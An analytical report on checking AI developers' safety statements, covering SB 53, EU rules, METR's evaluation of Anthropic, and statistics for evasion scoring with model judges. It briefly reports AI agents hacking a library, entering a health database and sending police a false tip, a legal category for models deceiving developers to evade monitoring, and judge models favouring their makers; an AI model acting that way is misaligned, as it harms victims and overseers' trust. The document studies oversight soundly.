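California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bans AI developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models or about how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law would therefore usually not cover a misleading statement about how ChatGPT treats a lonely teenager.

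The older unfair competition law, which California cites against OpenAI, covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Courts treat a statement as "fraudulent" under this law if it is likely to deceive members of the public. Unlike in ordinary fraud cases, a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or that anyone relied on it.

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the safety duties in the EU's AI Act. The Code commits them to giving the European Commission's AI Office their frameworks and detailed reports on their models, and the Act allows fines for misleading the Commission. The Code has no general ban on misleading the public.

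| | SB 53 | California's unfair competition law | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Those about catastrophic risk, its management or a large developer's compliance with its framework | Business statements on any subject | Documents for the AI Office and answers to the Commission's formal requests |
| What the enforcer must show | The statement was materially false or misleading | The public was likely to be deceived | The developer broke a duty in the Act, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information |
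| Is an honest mistake a defence? | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable | No | Not if the developer was negligent |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $2,500 per violation, plus court orders | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who can enforce it | The attorney general | Public prosecutors, and anyone who has lost money or property | The European Commission |

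SB 53's good-faith exception requires a statement to be both made in good faith and reasonable. Suppose the head of safety said that all five tests had finished because an internal dashboard wrongly showed them as complete. She spoke in good faith, and relying on the dashboard in a live interview was probably reasonable. If her team copied the same error into a model card after weeks of drafting, without opening the test logs, it would be harder to argue that the statement was reasonable. Under the unfair competition law, her state of mind wouldn't matter in either case, which may be one reason for a prosecutor to prefer that law despite its smaller penalty. The penalty can also add up if a court counts each misleading communication separately.

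Both California laws cover statements that are literally true but misleading. Samuel Bronston's answer about his company's Swiss bank account wasn't perjury, but a company that answered a safety question the same way could be liable under either law.

US courts generally treat a broad boast as puffery, sales talk that no reasonable person would rely on, so "we take safety extremely seriously" exposes a company to much less legal risk than "all five tests had finished". A lawyer who wants to reduce that risk will make a statement vaguer, and an auditor who scores statements for specificity will then mark it down. A high evasion score is therefore poor evidence that a company broke laws against misleading statements. The statements most worth checking for falsehood are often the specific ones, which get low evasion scores.

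The EU rules are stricter about vagueness when the Commission formally requests information. An "incomplete" answer can then lead to a fine, even if every sentence in it is true.

The unfair competition law can also apply to a company whose statements are candid, because a practice may be unlawful or unfair without deceiving anyone. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, four nonprofits sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over developing their most advanced models. The nonprofits quote the companies' leaders on the danger of catastrophe and write that "Defendants are not wrong". If suits like this succeed, developers may become less willing to talk openly about risk.

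Both regimes also require developers to explain changes to their frameworks. SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. A developer that follows the EU Code must include a dated changelog, with a version number, that describes how and why it updated the framework. This is a stronger requirement because the developer must describe the change as well as justify it. But neither text clearly requires a list of every weakened commitment, and by Zhu's strict measure, 64% of material changes were not clear from developers' accounts.

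No one seems to have publicly enforced SB 53's ban on misleading statements yet. California sued OpenAI under the unfair competition law and the public nuisance statute, although a plaintiff can use a breach of another law, such as SB 53, to show that a practice was "unlawful" under the unfair competition law. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 but had not announced a fine by early December. It is therefore still unclear how courts will apply "materially" or "reasonable under the circumstances" to a model card.

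### Where independent evidence comes from

Each of these tests depends on evidence, which often has to come from the developer. The main sources of evidence differ in who creates the records and who controls access to them.

| Source | Who creates the record | What it can settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report to a regulator | The developer | That an event happened, and when | Narrow definitions, and reports that the public can't read |
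| Report from a victim | The organisation attacked | What the model did outside the company | Covers only incidents that the victim noticed |
| Subpoena | The developer's staff, usually before any dispute | What the company knew, and when | Slow, and the company may resist |
| Whistleblower | An employee | Which records exist and where to look | May see only part of the company |
| Outside evaluator | The evaluator, from the developer's data | Whether the evidence supports the claim | The developer grants the access and may control publication |

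SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an attack on another company's servers that injured no one wouldn't qualify on that ground. It might qualify under a separate heading, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Journalists can't check a company's statement against the reports, because they are exempt from California's public records law, and the office's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027.

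Victims and reporters have supplied some of the missing information. The nonprofits' complaint cites press reports that AI agents tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico, got into an Australian government health database and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. It also cites reports that companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of such events. That range is a good reason to ask how a company defines an event before comparing its total with OpenAI's 80.

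A subpoena can reach records a company would never volunteer, but getting them can take a long legal fight. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to. The list of documents OpenAI handed over would largely settle that dispute, and the court may eventually see it.

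Whistleblowers can tell investigators which document to demand. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a breach of the law to recipients including the attorney general. These employees could therefore report a statement about catastrophic risk that they know is materially false. Employees' general opinions are less useful for checking a claim. The complaint against OpenAI quotes current and former staff on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control. Their view deserves attention, but it doesn't show that a sandbox leaked on a particular date.

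### METR inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators come closest to fully testing a safety claim, because they can compare it with the developer's private data. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR would see that information and publish its own conclusions.

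METR's first major assessment under the new arrangement appeared on 5 November and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

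Anthropic controls the redactions, but the terms have changed. METR states them at the top of each review:

| METR's work | What Anthropic could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report (20 October) | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions, and minor changes after Anthropic's feedback |
| Assessment of research speed (5 November) | Redact anything non-public, though METR could disclose this and whether its findings depended on it | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

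The first row comes from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which METR had agreed to write before the October announcement. The second comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The review under the harsher terms lost nothing, while the one under the better terms lost most of its key evidence. This is probably because Jurkovic and his co-authors worked only from Anthropic's own risk report, whereas the later team had extensive internal data and so had more secrets to remove. The veto was still worse for readers, who can see that METR had to leave evidence out of a published assessment but might never hear of a review that a company had vetoed.

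Anthropic said its redactions were aimed at confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly. METR acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

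This falls short of what Cotra had asked for in September. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can form their own views and tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. She accepted that some redaction is unavoidable and cited METR's report on the Hugging Face attack as a case where readers could interpret the evidence about as well as she could.

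Even with the redactions, METR's access revealed a gap between Anthropic's public and private statements that could not have been found by scoring the public text. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version, which METR had read. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that it was "plausible" the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

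The central estimate was below two, so the public claim is consistent with the evidence, but only barely. Anthropic left out the uncertainty. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A specificity score or a hedge count would have rated the published sentence higher than the more informative private one, because the published sentence is firm and includes a number.

METR's headline figure does not prove that the August statement was false. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, but that figure covers every cause of the speed-up. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would bring it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR also wouldn't have been surprised by a total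 as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 times the old rate, and it was measuring progress up to October, not August.

The difference between "below two" and "roughly two" was substantive. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

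An evaluator can also accept a conclusion but reject the argument for it. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that emerged after the model's release. An auditor who rated claims only as true or false would have counted this one in Anthropic's favor without recording how weak the report's evidence was.

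Outsiders have so far been unable to repeat METR's check. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White explained the redactions but declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The refusal is a non-answer by the definitions used for scoring answers, though an unusually candid one, and it leaves Parliament relying on METR's judgement about evidence that its members can't see.

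## Checking that the scores are right

Outsiders can reproduce an evasion score if the auditor publishes the transcripts, the rubric and the labels, unlike METR's check of Anthropic's research speed, which relied on evidence they can't see. But the auditor also needs to know how often the score is wrong, and nobody seems to have measured that on AI developers' answers.

### The missing test set

EvasionBench covers English-language earnings calls by US-listed companies from 2002 to 2022, and CLARITY covers interviews with US presidents. Ma and colleagues write that EvasionBench's limitations include its focus on a single field and the age of its transcripts. They also warn against using its output as the sole evidence for legal or regulatory action.

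The error rates will probably be different for safety researchers. Eva-4B tends to mark down direct answers that contain hedges, and safety researchers have good reason to hedge more than a finance chief describing last quarter's sales, because they talk about risks that nobody can measure precisely. If they do hedge more, the model's specificity will be lower on their answers than on the ones it was tested on.

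As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public set of AI developers' answers that people have labelled for evasion, but unlabelled answers are easy to find. After a June 2025 hearing, for example, Anthropic's co-founder answered House members' follow-up questions in writing (Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*). The document prints each reply under its question, so an auditor doesn't have to match them. Representative Seth Moulton asked which international norms on military AI should be non-negotiable, and the reply opens with Anthropic's commitment to responsible and safe AI. Someone labelling the reply would need to read all of it to decide whether that opening is a preamble or a deflection.

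### A validation plan

Before relying on a method, an auditor has to show that people can agree on which of these answers are evasive, and that the method matches their labels about equally well for every developer. One way to do this is as follows:

1. Draw answers at random from every developer to be scored and from each kind of text, including interviews, hearings and written replies. Record who asked each question, because hostile questioners get more evasion.
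2. Set aside a test set. Divide the material by interview, so that answers from one conversation never end up on both sides.
3. Write the rubric using the other answers, then publish it with a date before anyone labels the test set.
4. Remove the names of companies, products and people.
5. Have two people label every test answer independently, and a third settle the disagreements.
6. Report kappa for each pair of categories as well as overall.
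7. Run the method on the test set once, and report recall and specificity for each developer and kind of text.

The third step needs a trial run. Zhu issued a second codebook a day after the first, because six questions came up in the first pass through the safety frameworks that the original rules didn't cover. The new version also introduced the "partly announced" code, which applied to a third of the changes. An auditor who finds such a gap after labelling the test set has to either keep a bad rule or change it knowing how the change will affect each company.

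Hiding a developer's name doesn't always hide its identity, because a coder who knows the field will recognise Anthropic from the phrase "Responsible Scaling Policy". The auditor can ask coders to guess the developer after they label each answer. If they often guess correctly, the auditor should check whether they labelled the answers they recognised more leniently or more harshly than the others.

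The coders also need training. Thomas and colleagues had their coders study answers that an expert had already labelled, pass a quiz, and then attend daily sessions before starting on new material. The expert checked their work every week for drift (gradual changes in how they applied the labels).

Kappa has to be calculated separately for easy and hard cases, because agreement on easy cases can hide disagreement on hard ones. When Zhu compared repeat runs of the coding with the final codes, agreement on whether a change was announced was about 0.85 over all 710 commitments, but about 0.70 on those where there was a real choice between "announced", "partly announced" and "silent". Flat refusals could similarly raise an evasion study's overall kappa even if coders disagreed about polite deflections.

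The test set also has to be fairly large. Suppose it has 300 answers, 50 from each of six developers, and 20% are evasive. If the method catches 79% of the 60 evasive answers, the margin of error on its recall is about 10 percentage points. For one developer, with only ten evasive answers, the margin is 25 points. A set this size can show that a method works on AI developers in general, but not that it works equally well on each.

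### How many flags are right

To work out precision, write $b$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $s$ for specificity. Among $N$ answers, $Nb$ are evasive and the method flags $Nbr$ of them. The other $N(1-b)$ are responsive, and it wrongly flags $N(1-b)(1-s)$ of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{br}{br + (1-b)(1-s)}$$

The table uses a recall of 0.79 and a specificity of 0.90, close to what Gow and colleagues' phrase rules achieved on their test answers.

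| Evasive answers in 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 97 | 20% |
| 110 | 87 | 89 | 49% |
| 400 | 316 | 60 | 84% |

An auditor who tests a method on hostile Senate questioning might find that 84% of its flags are correct. If the auditor then runs it on friendly podcasts, where perhaps 11% of answers are evasive, about half of the flags will be wrong. Someone should therefore read every flagged answer before the auditor names a company. In the middle row, that means reading 176 answers to remove 89 mistakes, and the method still misses 23 evasive answers.

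### From a flag rate to an evasion rate

A method's false flags and misses don't usually cancel out, so the share of answers it flags differs from the share that are evasive. If $t$ is the true rate and $f$ is the flag rate, then

$$f = tr + (1-t)(1-s)$$

and solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{f + s - 1}{r + s - 1}$$

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges, whose scores researchers usually publish uncorrected.

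Suppose the method flags 20% of one developer's answers and 30% of another's. With the same recall and specificity as before, the corrected rates are 0.10/0.69 = 14.5% and 0.20/0.69 = 29%. The first company's rate falls by more than a quarter, while the second's hardly changes. For this method, the raw rate is too high when fewer than 32% of answers are evasive and too low when more than 32% are. The correction also widens the gap between the companies from 10 points to 14.5.

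The formula can also produce impossible results, such as a true rate of −3% when the flag rate is 8%. The auditor would report that as zero, but a negative result may mean the method's specificity on this developer's answers is higher than 0.90.

### Is the gap between two developers real?

After correction, the second developer looks twice as evasive as the first. Whether that is worth publishing depends on how many answers the auditor scored. With $n$ answers from each developer, the 95% interval for the gap is

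$$\frac{f_2 - f_1}{r+s-1} \;\pm\; 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{\frac{f_1(1-f_1)}{n} + \frac{f_2(1-f_2)}{n}}}{r+s-1}$$

With 100 answers from each developer, the corrected gap between them is 14.5 ± 17.3 points (about −3 to 32). This interval and the uncorrected one (−2 to 22) both include zero, so the two developers may be equally evasive. An auditor would need about 290 answers from each developer to have an 80% chance of detecting a 14.5-point gap.

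Even that is optimistic, because answers from the same interview aren't independent. A spokesperson who dodges one question about a test will probably dodge the next. If the 100 answers come from ten interviews and answers within an interview have a correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as 53 independent answers. The usual solution is to resample whole interviews at random, recalculate the gap several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

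The recall and specificity are estimates too. Lee and colleagues' interval includes this uncertainty. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the margin for one developer is

$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-t)^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_0} + t^2\,\frac{r(1-r)}{m_1}}}{r+s-1}$$

where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of responsive and evasive answers in the test set. For the second developer, a test set of 160 responsive and 40 evasive answers widens the margin from 13 points to 15.

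With so few answers, the auditor would do better to have coders read them all than to use the method. If coders had read the same 200 answers and found evasion rates of 14.5% and 29%, the interval for the gap would run from about 3 to 26 points, which excludes zero. The method's mistakes would no longer add noise.

Labeling a random sample by hand is hard to improve on, even when there are thousands of answers to score. Suppose 20% of a developer's answers are evasive and the auditor wants to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points. The table shows how many randomly chosen answers people would have to label.

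| How the auditor estimates the rate | Hand-labelled answers needed |
|---|---|
| From the hand labels alone | About 250 |
| By running the method on everything and correcting its flag rate | About 340 |
| By combining the hand labels with the method's flags | About 140 |

The correction formula comes last because it uses the hand labels only to measure the method's errors. The combined approach starts with the evasion rate among the hand-labelled answers. It raises that estimate if the method flags a larger share of answers in the full collection than in the labelled sample, and lowers it if the share is smaller. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that PPI++, an estimator of this kind, held up better than the correction formula when the judge was poor.

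Lee and colleagues prefer the correction formula because it still works when the share of evasive answers in the labelled sample differs from the share in the rest. That matters to an auditor who uses one set of labels for every developer to save a lot of reading, but not to one who labels a random sample of answers from the transcripts being scored.

### When one correction doesn't fit both companies

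Using one set of error rates for everyone assumes that the method is equally accurate for everyone. Suppose one company sends lawyers, who speak flatly, to interviews, and the other sends researchers, who hedge. The method's recall is 0.79 for both groups, but its specificity is 0.90 for the lawyers and 0.80 for the researchers, because it wrongly flags the researchers' hedges.

| | Lawyers | Researchers |
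|---|---|---|
| True evasion rate | 25% | 20% |
| Flag rate | 27% | 32% |
| "Corrected" rate, using the lawyers' error rates for both | 25% | 32% |

The researchers are less evasive but are scored as more evasive, and the correction widens this false gap from about 5 points to 7. Scoring more answers would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Fiedler found the same kind of reversal with real data. Two model judges graded two other models' answers to a set of biology questions. Fiedler measured each judge's quality as recall plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. One judge scored 0.53 on the first model's answers but 0.18 on the second's. Using one set of error rates for both models made a comparison come out confidently negative when the true difference was positive.

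Fiedler therefore recommends measuring this quality score separately for each party. If the scores clearly differ, the auditor needs separate corrections. If the interval for the difference includes zero, a shared correction may be acceptable, but this doesn't prove that the scores are the same, because a small test set will almost always produce an interval wide enough to include zero.

### How model judges lean

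Another weakness the auditor can test for is that the scores depend on which model is the judge. On EvasionBench's disputed answers, Claude tended to choose "direct", while Gemini was the most likely to choose "fully evasive". An auditor who switches judges between two annual reports could make every developer look worse even if none had changed how it answers. Eva-4B was also less accurate when Ma and colleagues trained it on the disputed answers with Claude's labels alone. Its macro-F1 was 80.6%, against 84.9% with the majority vote of three models.

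The order of the options also affects the result. In a separate check on 5,541 answers, Ma and colleagues had judges choose between two proposed labels, one of them from Claude. Claude's label won 63.5% of the time when it always came first and 68.6% when the order was random. If nothing else differed between the runs, Claude's label must have won about 74% of the time when it came second, roughly 10 points more than when it came first. An auditor who asks a model to choose between labels should run each choice in both orders and have a person review the answers where the result changes.

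### Do models favour their own writing?

Companies may use their own models to help draft blog posts and model cards, so an auditor has reason to check whether a judge favours text that it or a related model wrote. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, in which eight models answered 620 questions from doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote which. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places.

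Language models acting as judges can favor their own writing even when they use a detailed rubric. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used requirements that a computer can check, such as whether a text contains any commas. When a text failed a requirement, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it anyway if it was their own. On programming tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own code as with unrelated models' code. Such mistakes were rare, though, since GPT-5 judged 97% of all the tests correctly.

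Other researchers think most of the effect is an illusion. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that gets a question wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer, and so may pick its own wrong answer by chance. They compared how often judges chose their own wrong answers with how often they chose another model's equally wrong answers. This comparison removed 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average. Many of the models they tested are old and small, but the objection applies to newer ones too.

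Another test removed writing style by having ten models choose ingredients for a story from a fixed list and then grade each other's choices. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no preference for a model's own choices when the source was hidden, after adjusting for the quality of the choices and excluding two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. But labelling a selection "your own" instead of "another language model's" raised its score by 0.3 to 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true.

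Self-preference is therefore probably smaller than the first two studies suggest. The labels are the easier problem to fix, since an auditor can leave them out.

### When a developer's model grades the developer

Evasion scoring mostly deals with people's words, so a model's bias towards the company that made it is a bigger worry than its bias towards its own writing. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026), a preregistered study, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. It measured bias on a scale where 1 would mean that a model is entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04, while models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear bias. For each of the four companies whose models showed bias, the newest model tested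 was the least biased.

A keyword search found that Anthropic's models doubted a story was real in 22% of their responses to stories about Anthropic, compared with 9% for stories about other companies. This matters to an auditor who wants a model to check claims against evidence, because using a model that dismisses damaging evidence as fake would be worse than not using one.

Models seem to favor their own makers much less when the task is narrow. Finke and Casper also used models to grade the responses against a written rubric, and checked whether these judges graded differently when the story was about their own maker. They found no such effect for any of the seven companies. The judges were not told which model wrote each response, but the grading prompt named the company in the story, so they could have favored their maker. This result is encouraging for narrow questions such as "Does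 the reply give a date?", but less so for broad ones such as "Is this company being candid?"

The direction of any bias is also hard to predict. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models read a post tagged with an AI company's name and estimated how likely language models were to lead to human-level AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the same estimate when the tag named OpenAI, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a slightly lower one when the tag named Google.

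Zhu's study of safety frameworks shows how hard it is to rule out bias from a conflict of interest afterwards. Anthropic's Claude models helped code and recheck every framework, including Anthropic's own. When repeat runs disagreed with the existing codes, Zhu reread the passages and moved nine changes from "partly announced" to "announced". Most of them came from Anthropic's version 3.0, so the rereading lowered Anthropic's silent revision rate. Zhu published the reasoning for each decision, and all of them may be right. But a reader can't tell whether another company's model would have produced the same disagreements, or different ones that made Anthropic look worse. Agreement between two versions of Claude doesn't settle this, because they could share a bias.

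It's fairer to score every company with the same judges, chosen from developers that aren't being scored, than to exclude a model only when its own developer is being scored. Judges differ in strictness, so changing the panel for one company can skew the comparison. Taking Claude off the panel for Anthropic, for example, would remove the judge most likely to label answers "direct", and Anthropic would face a stricter panel than its competitors. A small model such as Eva-4B isn't necessarily neutral, because it may have picked up the leanings of the models that labelled its training data.

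If that isn't possible, a panel of judges from several companies is the next best choice. Both Ansari and colleagues and Finke and Casper recommend one, though Finke and Casper add that journalists and researchers might prefer to use no AI at all. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and that the quality of the judges mattered more than how many companies they came from. They also found that judges disagreed more on the items where bias was worst, so disagreement is a useful sign that a person should check the answer.

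An auditor can also test directly whether a judge favours its own developer, by running it twice on the same 100 answers, first with that developer named as the speaker and then with a competitor. Suppose 14 labels change, and 12 of them are more lenient when the judge's own developer is named. Chance would produce a split at least that lopsided only about 1% of the time, so the auditor should replace the judge. If no labels change, the judge may still be biased by clues in the text about who is speaking, so the auditor should also check its recall and specificity against human labels, separately for its own developer and for the others.

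Zhu has released a sample of 50 commitments with instructions so that another person can code it independently. If a human and a model from another company both coded the sample, their results could show whether the Claude models had treated Anthropic differently. However, 50 commitments across seven developers would reveal only a large bias.

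## Publishing and using the scores

Even an accurate evasion rate doesn't explain why a company's executives aren't answering questions. They may be hiding bad news, protecting a trade secret or following a lawyer's advice, or they may not know the answer. Many readers of a published score will assume the executives are hiding bad news, so its publisher should know how well the evidence supports that assumption.

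### Why executives decline to answer

Gow and colleagues used their phrase rules to test several explanations for non-answers on earnings calls. One was competition, because an answer that informs investors also informs rivals. They measured competition in four ways, including how closely a company's description of its products resembles other companies' descriptions. On every measure, companies facing more competition gave more non-answers, but the effect was small. When competition was one standard deviation higher, the non-answer rate was 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points higher, compared with an average rate of 11%.

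The subject of the question mattered more. Within the same call, a question that named a product or an organisation was about 6.5 points more likely to get a non-answer than one that didn't. Comparing questions within a call rules out differences between companies and dates as explanations, and an auditor can do the same by comparing questions within an interview. If a developer declines 30% of questions about how it built its model but only 5% of questions about safety tests, trade secrecy is a plausible explanation, though less so if the percentages are reversed. The two subjects overlap, however, because a question about what a model's safeguards block is also a question about a product.

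Bad news was only weakly linked to non-answers. Companies whose future profits were one standard deviation higher had non-answer rates just 0.2 to 0.4 points lower, so a high rate of open refusals is weak evidence that a company is in trouble. Covert evasion, which the phrase rules can't detect, may be stronger evidence. Liang and Carrasco Kind (2025), in *How do managers' non-responses during earnings calls affect analyst forecasts*, cite a 2022 study in which irrelevant answers to investors' questions predicted poor financial results.

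Executives also answer more questions when their companies need money. Gow and colleagues found fewer non-answers at companies that were about to raise capital, and found that non-answers fell at financially distressed companies after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. But executives were less willing to answer questions about future results than other questions, and this gap widened before a sale of shares or debt, when an optimistic forecast is more likely to lead to a lawsuit. An AI developer's evasion rate could therefore fall before a funding round or rise during a lawsuit without any change in how open the company wants to be about safety. An auditor who compares two years should note any funding rounds and lawsuits in each.

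### Can listeners tell one silence from another?

Liang and Carrasco Kind tested whether financial analysts can interpret non-answers. If analysts could recognise the ones that conceal bad news, they would lower their forecasts and become more accurate. Otherwise, they would disagree about what the non-answers meant and make larger errors.

The researchers had GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.3 look for non-answers in 107,564 exchanges between analysts and managers of large US companies from 2019 to 2024. They compared GPT-4's count for each of 4,284 calls with the analysts' forecasts. Each extra non-answer was associated with increases in forecast error and in disagreement among analysts, equal to about 8% and 4% of their respective averages. These analysts were professionals who had often asked the questions themselves, so a newspaper reader probably can't do better when a company doesn't answer.

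The result doesn't prove that the non-answers caused the errors. In an unpredictable quarter, managers have more reason not to answer and analysts find it harder to forecast. Liang and Carrasco Kind compared each company with itself at other times, but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

Investors seem to react badly to non-answers, whatever the reason for them. Barth, Mansouri and Wöbbeking applied their phrase list to 1.2 million answers by managers of large US companies from 2002 to 2019. According to Wöbbeking's summary, *Analysis of earnings calls*, share prices fell after calls in which managers dodged questions, and investors paid more to insure themselves against further falls. Wöbbeking concludes that managers who withhold answers harm their own companies. His summary doesn't give the size of the fall. Managers dodged most when questions were harsh or about the future, so part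 of the fall may reflect whatever had worried the analysts.

A published evasion score could harm a developer even if the developer had a good reason for withholding information. That is an argument for publishing the reason along with the score.

### Recording a stated reason

AI developers sometimes give reasons for not answering that would be unusual on an earnings call, such as Anthropic's concern about helping malicious actors. Liang and Carrasco Kind's instructions to the models divide non-answers into unexplained refusals, lack of information, legal limits, promises to return to the question, and irrelevant answers. A scorer could start with these categories, but would need to add hazardous detail and commercial secrecy for AI developers.

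The scorer should also record whether the reason covers what the interviewer asked. The table shows this for the question of whether all five biological-weapons tests had finished before the release.

| Stated reason | What to check | Does it cover the question about the five tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Security or hazardous detail | Would the answer itself help an attacker? | Probably not. It could cover the content of the tests, but not whether they had finished |
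| Commercial secrecy | Would a rival learn something useful, and has the company already published it? | Doubtful, if the company normally reports that its tests are complete |
| Legal advice | Is there a lawsuit or investigation, and does it concern this subject? | Yes, if someone is suing over the release |
| Doesn't know | Who would know, and could the speaker have asked? | In a live interview, yes. In a letter, no, because the company has the test logs |
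| Will answer later | By what date, and did the answer arrive? | Only until that date |
| None | Did the interviewer ask for one? | No |

The reason a spokesperson gives for not answering belongs in a separate column and shouldn't change the score. If citing security earned credit, spokespeople would learn to cite it. A scorer usually can't tell whether a reason is sincere, but can tell whether it fits the question. If it fits poorly, an interviewer can ask a narrower question, such as "Without describing the tests, can you say whether they had finished?"

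A person should do this coding, or at least check it if a model does it. GPT-4 classed 28% of the non-answers it found as promises to return to the question, whereas Llama did so for only 4% of those it found. Both models are now old, but the categories also overlap. For example, "I don't have that number, let me get back to you" is both a claim of ignorance and a promise.

The evidence doesn't support telling developers that giving a reason for a refusal will protect them. Only unexplained refusals had a consistent relationship with worse forecasts, but legal reasons made up less than 3% of the non-answers that GPT-4 sorted, too few to detect an effect. The estimated effect of a legal reason on analysts' disagreement was larger than that of an unexplained refusal, but it was so imprecise that it could easily be due to chance.

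### How speakers adapt

Companies change their wording once they know software is reading it. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, using Loughran and McDonald's word lists, which became a standard tool for investors' software after they were published in 2011.

The SEC keeps a log of who downloads each company's filings. Cao and colleagues counted a download as a machine's if it came from a web crawler or from an address that fetched the filings of more than 50 companies in one day. They used past downloads to estimate how many machine readers each company could expect. They collected 438,752 annual and quarterly reports from 2003 to 2016, and about 158,500 of these had the data needed for the main comparison.

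If companies were writing for machines, those that expected more machine readers should have started to avoid the listed words after 2011, but not the words in the older Harvard psychology dictionary, which had been public for many years. In the table, a negative number means that use of the words fell more at companies that expected more machine readers.

| Word list | Change after 2011 (regression coefficient) |
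|---|---|
| Negative words, Loughran and McDonald | −0.050 to −0.062 |
| Negative words, Harvard dictionary | +0.010 to +0.029 |
| Legal words, such as "claimant" | −0.056 to −0.057 |
| Weak modals, such as "could" | −0.028 to −0.034 |
| Uncertainty words, such as "approximate" | −0.016 to −0.021 |
| Strong modals, such as "always" | −0.007 to −0.008 |

The contrast between the two lists of negative words is good evidence that the companies were responding to the new lists. If business had improved at companies with many machine readers, we would expect them to have used fewer negative words from both. According to the abstract of the published version of *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, the effect was stronger at companies that needed outside finance or had less to fear from lawsuits.

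The declines in weak modals and uncertainty words are a reason to worry about publishing a hedge count for AI developers. A developer could improve its score by deleting "may" and "could" from its model cards, and its claims would then sound more confident even though they were based on the same tests.

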